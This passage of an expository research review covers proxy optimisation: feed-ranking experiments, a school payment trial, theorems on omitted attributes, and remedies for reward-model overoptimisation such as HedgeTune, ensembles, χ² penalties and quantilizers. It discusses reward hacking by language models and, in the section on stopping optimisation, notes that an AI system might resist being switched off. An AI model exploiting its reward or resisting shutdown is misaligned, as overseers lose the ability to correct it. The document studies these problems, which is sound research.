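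Users' stated preferences are also an incomplete proxy. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets shown to each user by stated preference, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. A platform that optimised for stated preferences might therefore please its users but do little to improve relations between political groups.

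If engagement ranking has passed the point where true utility peaks, optimising somewhat less for engagement should help. Stray, Baker and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, tested something close to this in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). Over six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and curious posts up and insulting ones down. Another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and a third added news from credible sources.

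Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by an average of 0.03 standard deviations across the five alternatives. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as it had grown every two and a half years in the United States over the past few decades. Well-being didn't change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

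Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimiser that has reached the proxy's maximum can't improve an omitted attribute without lowering the proxy. The rise on X suggests that its feed had not reached that maximum for engagement, at least as measured by desktop users' active time.

The five alternatives in this experiment each change the feed in a different way, so they don't form a curve. The direct test would be to raise the weight on engagement in steps, keep everything else fixed, and measure users' welfare at each step. No one seems to have published such a test, though a platform could easily run one. Stray and colleagues caution that their extension reached only desktop feeds and couldn't change what people chose to post, so platforms might achieve larger effects.

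### Paying for mathematics

Schools offer a cleaner test of what happens to attributes that a proxy omits, because researchers can assign a reward to some schools at random and test pupils in subjects that the reward does not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, predicted that rewarding the measurable part of a job would draw effort away from the rest. In their model, the incentive for the measurable task should be weaker when the competing tasks are harder to measure.

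A simple version of the model shows how this can produce a peak. Suppose a pupil divides effort between mathematics (e₁) and reading (e₂). Each unit of effort brings a reward of b₁ or b₂, which includes the pupil's own motivation. The personal cost of effort is

½e₁² + ½e₂² + δe₁e₂

where δ measures how much work on one subject makes work on the other more tiring. The pupil adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

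1. For mathematics, b₁ = e₁ + δe₂.
2. For reading, b₂ = e₂ + δe₁.
3. Solving the two together gives e₁ = (b₁ − δb₂)/(1 − δ²) and e₂ = (b₂ − δb₁)/(1 − δ²).

Raising the reward for mathematics therefore always increases e₁ and reduces e₂, until reading reaches zero. Now let δ be 0.5 and b₂ be 1, and suppose that learning in each subject has diminishing returns, so that true utility is √e₁ + √e₂:

| Reward for mathematics | Effort on mathematics | Effort on reading | True utility |
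|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.73 |
| 1.75 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.41 |

True utility rises at first because the pupil works harder in total, then falls as the loss of reading outweighs the extra mathematics. Without diminishing returns, it would keep rising. Because total effort has no fixed limit in this model, true utility rises again once the pupil has stopped reading altogether, but it returns to its earlier peak only when the reward reaches 3.

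For *Multitasking, Dynamic Complementarities, and Incentives*, Fryer and Holden (2013) ran the experiment in Houston. They randomly chose 25 of 50 public schools with low mathematics scores. In those 25, ten- and eleven-year-olds earned $2 for each objective they mastered in a mathematics program. Their parents earned the same amount, plus $20 for each progress meeting they attended. Teachers were also paid for the meetings and could earn bonuses for test results. The other 25 schools had the program but not these payments. Pupils and parents earned nothing for reading.

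The table shows the effects in standard deviations, for all pupils and for those whose earlier mathematics scores were in the lowest and highest fifths:

| Outcome | All pupils | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives mastered | +1.09 | +0.69 | +1.66 |
| State mathematics test | +0.08 | about 0 | +0.23 |
| State reading test | −0.08 | −0.17 | about 0 |
| Mathematics two years later | – | +0.02 | +0.27 |
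| Reading two years later | – | −0.22 | +0.02 |

The number of objectives mastered more than doubled, but measured in standard deviations, the gain on the state mathematics test was less than a tenth as large. This was partly because the program and the test covered different material. Only 105 of the program's 152 objectives matched a state standard, and 91 of those fell within three of the test's six sections. Mastering objectives was therefore an imperfect proxy even for mathematics.

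For the average pupil, this trial shows little more than a fall in an omitted attribute. If a standard deviation counts equally in both subjects, the gain in mathematics and the loss in reading roughly cancel, leaving true utility about where it began. On a second standardised test, mathematics didn't improve detectably and reading fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which would be a net loss.

The lowest fifth provides the strongest evidence for (c). These pupils did more of the paid work but showed no gain on the state mathematics test, and they fell behind in reading and were still behind two years after the payments stopped. The highest fifth gained in mathematics without falling behind in reading. Fryer and Holden explain the difference with a version of the model in which abler pupils get more out of each unit of effort and so lose less in the other subject. Another possibility is that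 the strongest pupils had more spare time and energy. Averaging the two groups would hide the lasting loss in the lowest fifth.

The trial did briefly vary the pressure. Without warning, the researchers raised the pupils' payment from $2 to $4 for four weeks, and later to $6 for one week. The proxy, objectives mastered per week, rose from 2.05 at $2 to 3.52 at $4 and 5.80 at $6. These periods were too short to give separate results for reading, so the trial doesn't show how true utility changed as the payment rose.

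### Why human curves are rare

Every point on a curve needs a new measurement of what people care about, which takes a lot of work. Stiennon and colleagues' training data took thousands of hours of labelers' time, even though it covered only the narrow task of summarising posts. Effects on people's lives are harder to detect than the quality of a summary because they are often tiny compared with the differences between individuals. A simple comparison needs about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, the size of the effect on political hostility. Comparing people with their own earlier answers lowers that number, but a curve still needs several groups.

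The fall is also harder to observe when effects take time to appear. The warm versions of the chatbot would have tested well ahead at the end of the first session, but their lead would have been much smaller a month later. In Houston, researchers had to wait two years to learn that the loss in reading had lasted among pupils who began with the lowest mathematics scores. By the time such results arrive, a company has usually changed its product several times, so nobody can plot the effects of a fixed proxy.

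Organisations also tend to stop when harm becomes obvious. OpenAI monitored its update for two days, changed the model's instructions on the third, and started restoring the old version on the fourth. That was good for users, but it means nobody knows how much worse a more heavily optimised version would have been. Where harm is slow or hard to see, optimisation may continue past the peak without anyone measuring the decline. Published cases may therefore overrepresent proxies that failed quickly and visibly, compared with those that are still useful or do slow damage.

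## Whether the peak can be found and optimisation stopped there

A designer who expects a proxy to eventually do harm can restrict what the optimiser changes, revise the proxy, or stop optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study these options in the model they used to prove their theorems about harm. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that true utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex. Roughly, as an attribute grows, each extra unit adds no more utility than the last and uses no fewer resources.

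### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Optimisation does harm in this model by taking resources from attributes the proxy omits, so one remedy is to forbid that. Suppose the optimiser must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy is true utility with those values filled in. Then the proxy equals true utility in every state the optimiser can reach, so raising the proxy raises true utility (Proposition 2).

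In the recommender system, suppose all four attributes start at 4.5 and the proxy includes ad revenue and engagement quality. If content diversity and community well-being must stay at 4.5, the optimiser can raise the other two to at most 5.45 each. True utility rises from 18 to 19.9, which is also the peak of the unrestricted run, and stays there.

Holding the omitted attributes fixed also blocks useful trades. If revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7, all resources are already in use, and reaching the best state requires taking some from the omitted attributes. The restriction therefore leaves true utility at 16 out of a possible 20.

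The optimiser also needs information about which attributes to hold fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to provide when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Approximate methods penalise overall change to the world, which can also rule out harmless changes.

### When the only safe choice is to switch off at once

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy lets the designer look at the world at regular intervals. Each time, the designer can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off.

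Inspecting the optimiser and then switching it off cannot guarantee a gain if the designer must prepare for the worst possible optimiser. Such an optimiser might raise revenue by a tiny amount while destroying a huge amount of diversity. This is allowed in the model because the proxy still improves, and the damage can exceed any limit before the first inspection. The best guaranteed result is therefore no change, which the designer gets by switching the optimiser off immediately (Proposition 3).

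Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and add an assumption that the optimiser is "efficient". An efficient optimiser never chooses a state if another state with at least as high a proxy value would change some attribute less and no attribute more. It can still cut diversity, but only to increase revenue or engagement.

### Naming what matters most now

If the optimiser is efficient, the designer can choose a proxy that is safe to optimise at first. Suppose the proxy includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities (those where a unit of resource adds most to true utility), uses the current values of the others, and trades off the included attributes as true utility does. By Theorem 3, every efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, provided the state remains close enough to the starting state.

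The proof compares what a unit of resource is worth in different places:

1. Since there is a gap between the sensitivities of included and omitted attributes, some number α lies inside it. The gap persists in a small region around the start.
2. Within that region, a unit of resource is worth more than α in an included attribute and less than α in an omitted one.
3. An efficient optimiser never raises an omitted attribute, and spends whatever it frees on included ones. To a first approximation, each unit it moves therefore adds to true utility.
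4. The approximation error grows with the square of the distance, so over short distances the gain is larger.

This also helps to explain why true utility often rises at first. People tend to set targets for whatever seems most lacking, as when a department with few publications sets a target for publications, and true utility is probably highly sensitive to those attributes at the time. If the designer builds the proxy from whatever is easiest to measure, the theorem gives no reason to expect a rise.

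The guarantee stops holding as the world changes, so the designer has to update the proxy before the optimiser leaves the safe region. By Proposition 4, repeated updates keep raising true utility if the optimiser moves slowly enough between inspections. In the example that starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two attributes at 7, the designer should put revenue and engagement in the proxy and switch the optimiser off when true utility reaches 20, where it is equally sensitive to all four attributes. If the optimiser continues until revenue and engagement reach 6, true utility falls to 19.5.

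This procedure can get stuck below the best state. Suppose the proxy can include only two attributes, and revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 3 while well-being is at 8.54. The three low attributes are equally sensitive, so whichever two the designer includes, the optimiser might take resources from the third. No pair guarantees an improvement, so true utility stays at 17.5.

### Combining the two remedies

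Holding omitted attributes fixed solves that problem. At each inspection, the designer names only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, while the optimiser leaves the rest alone. Resources can then flow only from where they do least good to where they do most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to the best feasible state (Proposition 5). From the position where the other procedure got stuck, it takes three steps:

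| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8.54 | 17.5 |
| Revenue and well-being | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| Engagement and revenue | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.40 | 19.4 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |

Every one of these proxies is incomplete, and the first would do harm if the optimiser were free to cut the other attributes.

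The proof does not cover the case where the least sensitive attribute is already at its floor. No resources can then be taken from that attribute, and the procedure stops even if other trades would help. The designer can avoid this by choosing the least sensitive attribute that is still above its floor.

### Neth's objection

Neth replies that these remedies require the measurements that proxies were meant to replace. Any attribute might become the most or least sensitive, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. Calculating sensitivities also requires knowing how true utility changes. The designer also can't be sure an attribute is held fixed without being able to measure it.

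The objection is strong, but it slightly overstates what choosing the attributes requires. Comparing two sensitivities means asking whether a little more of the resource would do more good in one place or the other. Even without a numerical measure of rigour, a head of department can judge that staff should spend their next free afternoon checking results instead of writing another paper. Optimising for rigour is harder, because the proxy then has to measure it.

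### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding rule, "chill optimization". The designer optimises the best available proxy, stops when true utility starts to fall, tries to construct a better proxy, and repeats. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling.

In the world of happiness and beauty, starting with 3 of each, a designer who optimises happiness stops when it reaches 3.58, with true utility at 6.58. Optimising beauty from there moves some resources back, and true utility peaks at 6.64, the highest value possible. The designer doesn't need to know how much true utility has changed, but must be able to measure beauty. In other worlds, the procedure can stop short of the best state. If optimising the first proxy lowers true utility immediately, people lose a little before the designer reacts.

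This rule is less safe if the designers are slow to notice the decline. In the earlier recommender run, all attributes start at 4.5 and true utility starts at 18. If the designers notice the decline when the omitted attributes have fallen to 3, true utility is 18.8, and people are still better off than at the start. If they notice only when those attributes reach 2, it is 17.6, and people are worse off.

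Neth adds that the designer has to work out what caused a decline in true utility, since a disaster or a hostile competitor could lower it while optimising the proxy was still beneficial. Institutions may also have legal reasons to continue optimising, and an AI system might resist being switched off. He cites some evidence of such resistance in language models, though it is unclear how much of it is role-play. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule avoids the need to observe true reward, but it requires a reliable limit on how far the proxy can diverge from it.

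### HedgeTune

With language models, developers can sometimes calculate where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues do this with HedgeTune, which needs a sample of responses scored by both the proxy and a trusted measure, such as a stronger model. From these it estimates r(u), the average true reward at proxy rank u. For best-of-n, it then solves

the average of r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹, over all ranks u, = 0

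The left side is the slope of average true reward as n increases. At the solution, the true reward gained from ranks that become more likely to win equals the true reward lost from the rest.

In the earlier example of r(u) = u − u⁹, best-of-n gives an average true reward of n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 9). The slope is zero when n + 9 = 3(n + 1), so the best choice is n = 3.

Khalaf and colleagues also apply the method to soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). A smaller λ weakens the preference for the top score. In one test, they used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the rewards so that the proxy was wrong only for the top 5%. With the best λ, soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more.

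In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a gold reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the preference labels wrong. They used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. HedgeTune found the peak when there was one. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was not to optimise at all.

These tests cover imperfect imitation and artificial errors, but not proxies that omit an attribute. In principle HedgeTune would also handle an omission if the trusted scores include the missing attribute. If those scores come from a judge that omits it too, the calculated peak will be later than the true one.

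A small sample gives little information about the very top of the ranking, so developers can estimate an early peak with few trusted scores but need far more to estimate a late one.

### Subtracting an uncertainty estimate

A reward model is more likely to be wrong about responses unlike those it learned from. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of such responses without measuring true reward. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. This network tends to make larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the proxy score, a step they call "caution".

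They tested it with a language model of 3 billion parameters and best-of-n up to 512. The true reward was whether the answer was correct. They trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then also tried it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied reasoning benchmark (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512:

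| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raised the peak by 3.3 points and reduced the later decline from 7.7 points to 1.5. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but that figure matches the difference between caution's peak and the reward model's score at 512 samples. When both are measured at 512 samples, the relative improvement is about 13%.

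On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most typical response without using the reward model worked best, which suggests that the reward model was a poor guide there.

In one case, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format. Caution moved it to 996th place. Some of the gain may therefore come from favouring familiar formats. A more accurate second network tended to do worse, apparently because it could also reproduce the features of unusual responses.

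Caution is unreliable when typical responses already exploit what the proxy omits. If a rubric gives no credit for accuracy and the model often makes confident errors, those errors won't look unusual. The experiments don't test this case, because they use a general reward model whose errors arose in ordinary training.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If the models overrate different responses, combining their scores removes some of the errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares averaging the scores with two rules that are more pessimistic, one that takes the lowest score and one that lowers the average when the models disagree.

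*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) measured performance with a gold reward model. In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the gold score never fell when either of two pessimistic rules was used to combine the ensemble's rewards. With simple averaging, it fell when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced the fall but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. If a curve doesn't decline within the tested range, the fall may have been eliminated, or the peak may lie beyond that range.

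Training several large models is expensive. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave one reward model three output layers, each producing its own score. This approach reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Ensembles can't correct errors that all their members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that language models still exploited several such errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when only their fine-tuning differed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble leads to the model that scores highest on its members' average reward, including any bias they share.

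Proxies that all omit the same attribute share an error of this kind. Suppose two proxies for the recommender system include only revenue and engagement, one with weights of 2 and 1, the other with 1 and 2. Optimising either alone ends at a true utility of 13.4. Averaging them corrects the weights, and optimising the average ends at 14.1, but diversity and well-being still fall to their floors. A third proxy that included well-being would help protect it. Neth similarly argues that a set of measures still misses whatever none of them covers.

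### Penalising departures from familiar behaviour

Developers often have a base policy, a way of behaving that already works tolerably well. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. It counts optimisation as reward hacking if it lowers true reward below the base policy's level, which is the net loss in claim (c).

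Their remedy penalises the χ² (chi-squared) divergence from the base policy. For each situation and action, divide its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy and subtract 1. The χ² divergence is the average of this over what the new policy does. Their Theorem 5.1 guarantees a minimum gain. Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation:

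1. Write the proxy as r × true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r².
2. A policy at divergence χ² can change the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times √χ². The remainder therefore adds at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy.
3. Any further gain in the proxy must come from true reward, so

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

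For example, if r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375 standard deviations. If r is only 0.3, the same proxy gain guarantees no true gain, because the remainder could account for up to 0.95, and so for all of it. Developers need to estimate r to use the rule, but they can do so before optimisation starts, while behaviour is still familiar.

The χ² divergence grows much faster than KL when extremely rare responses become more common. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed scores, raising the share of extreme outputs from one in a billion to 1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

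Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to how often the system reaches each situation, because small changes in its actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed the distribution of actions but led to dangerous glucose levels. For a chatbot giving single replies, penalising changes in the distribution of actions is equivalent to penalising changes in how often it reaches each situation.

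One of their tests has a clearly omitted attribute. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy ignored the political cost of some restrictions. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health, and in the language-model test a smaller reward model stood in for a larger one. The table gives median true reward, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Training | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Language model |
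|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Without a penalty, optimisation left all three systems well below where they started. With the χ² penalty, they improved. In the pandemic test, the gain was only about 11% of what training on true reward achieved, and a KL penalty on situations alone did better than the χ² penalty, at −10.24. Preventing harm from omitting an attribute was easier than improving that attribute.

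Laidlaw and colleagues used true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a developer may not be able to do. Their formula for setting the strength in advance multiplies the proxy's standard deviation by √(1 − r²), and the resulting penalty could be too weak for some omissions. If an omitted attribute barely varies under the base policy, the correlation r may look close to 1 and the recommended penalty close to zero. The theorem avoids this by excluding anything the base policy never does, but a training algorithm has to enforce that exclusion. The KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested acted much like stopping early, so not every penalty improves the path that optimisation takes.

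### Quantilizers

A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions, such as those people would take. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, designed it for goals that leave out some of what people care about, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. This makes no action more than ten times as likely as it would be in a random choice from the whole set, so the expected hidden harm is at most ten times as large.

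Suppose people might choose any of 1,000 plans with equal probability, and the proxy scores them evenly from 0.001 to 1. True utility equals the proxy, except that the top-scoring plan has a hidden cost of 10:

| Fraction kept | Chance of the costly plan | Average proxy | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Top half | 0.2% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
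| Top 1% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Top plan only | 100% | 1.00 | −9.00 |

True utility still rises and then falls as the quantilizer becomes more selective. The guarantee limits the damage at each setting, but finding the best one requires an estimate of the hidden cost under ordinary behaviour. Here that cost averages 0.01, and the best fraction to keep is about 14%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, but raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The risk also compounds over repeated choices. If one choice can make an action ten times as likely, ten choices in a row can make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely. Comments on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* raise this problem and suggest best-of-n as a simple substitute, since it makes no response more than n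 times as likely.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. One was a pinball game where players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The proxy was the game's score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball. Carey also trained systems only to imitate human players.

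Quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than full optimisation in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in a task where a simulated robot had to hop, and only when they kept the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, even though pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only a limited sample of human play to learn from.

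*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limiting optimisation is unlikely to be worth the loss of performance, because it restricts useful planning along with harmful planning. The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans, which can prevent strategies that take several steps to exploit a reward.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | Effect on the curve | What it requires | Test with an omitted attribute |
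|---|---|---|---|
| Holding omitted attributes fixed | Removes the fall | Control over every omitted attribute | Theory only |
| Updating the proxy | Moves the peak further and higher | Current sensitivities | Theory only |
| Stopping when things get worse | Says when to stop | The direction of true utility | Theory only |
| HedgeTune | Says when to stop | A sample of true scores | No |
| Caution | Raises the peak and flattens the fall | Examples of typical responses | No |
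| Ensembles | Flatten the fall or delay it | Models with different errors | No |
| χ² penalty | Limits the fall and can raise true reward | A good base policy and an estimate of r | Yes, with a small gain |
| Quantilizers | Limit the fall at a chosen setting | A trusted set of actions | Yes, better than optimisation but not imitation |

To protect an omitted attribute, a remedy needs information about it from a source other than the proxy. HedgeTune uses trusted scores. The χ² penalty and quantilizers get the information indirectly from existing behaviour, which may preserve attributes that nobody has thought to measure. Caution gives weaker protection of the same kind because it favours typical responses. An ensemble gives no such protection if all its members omit the attribute, even when they agree closely.
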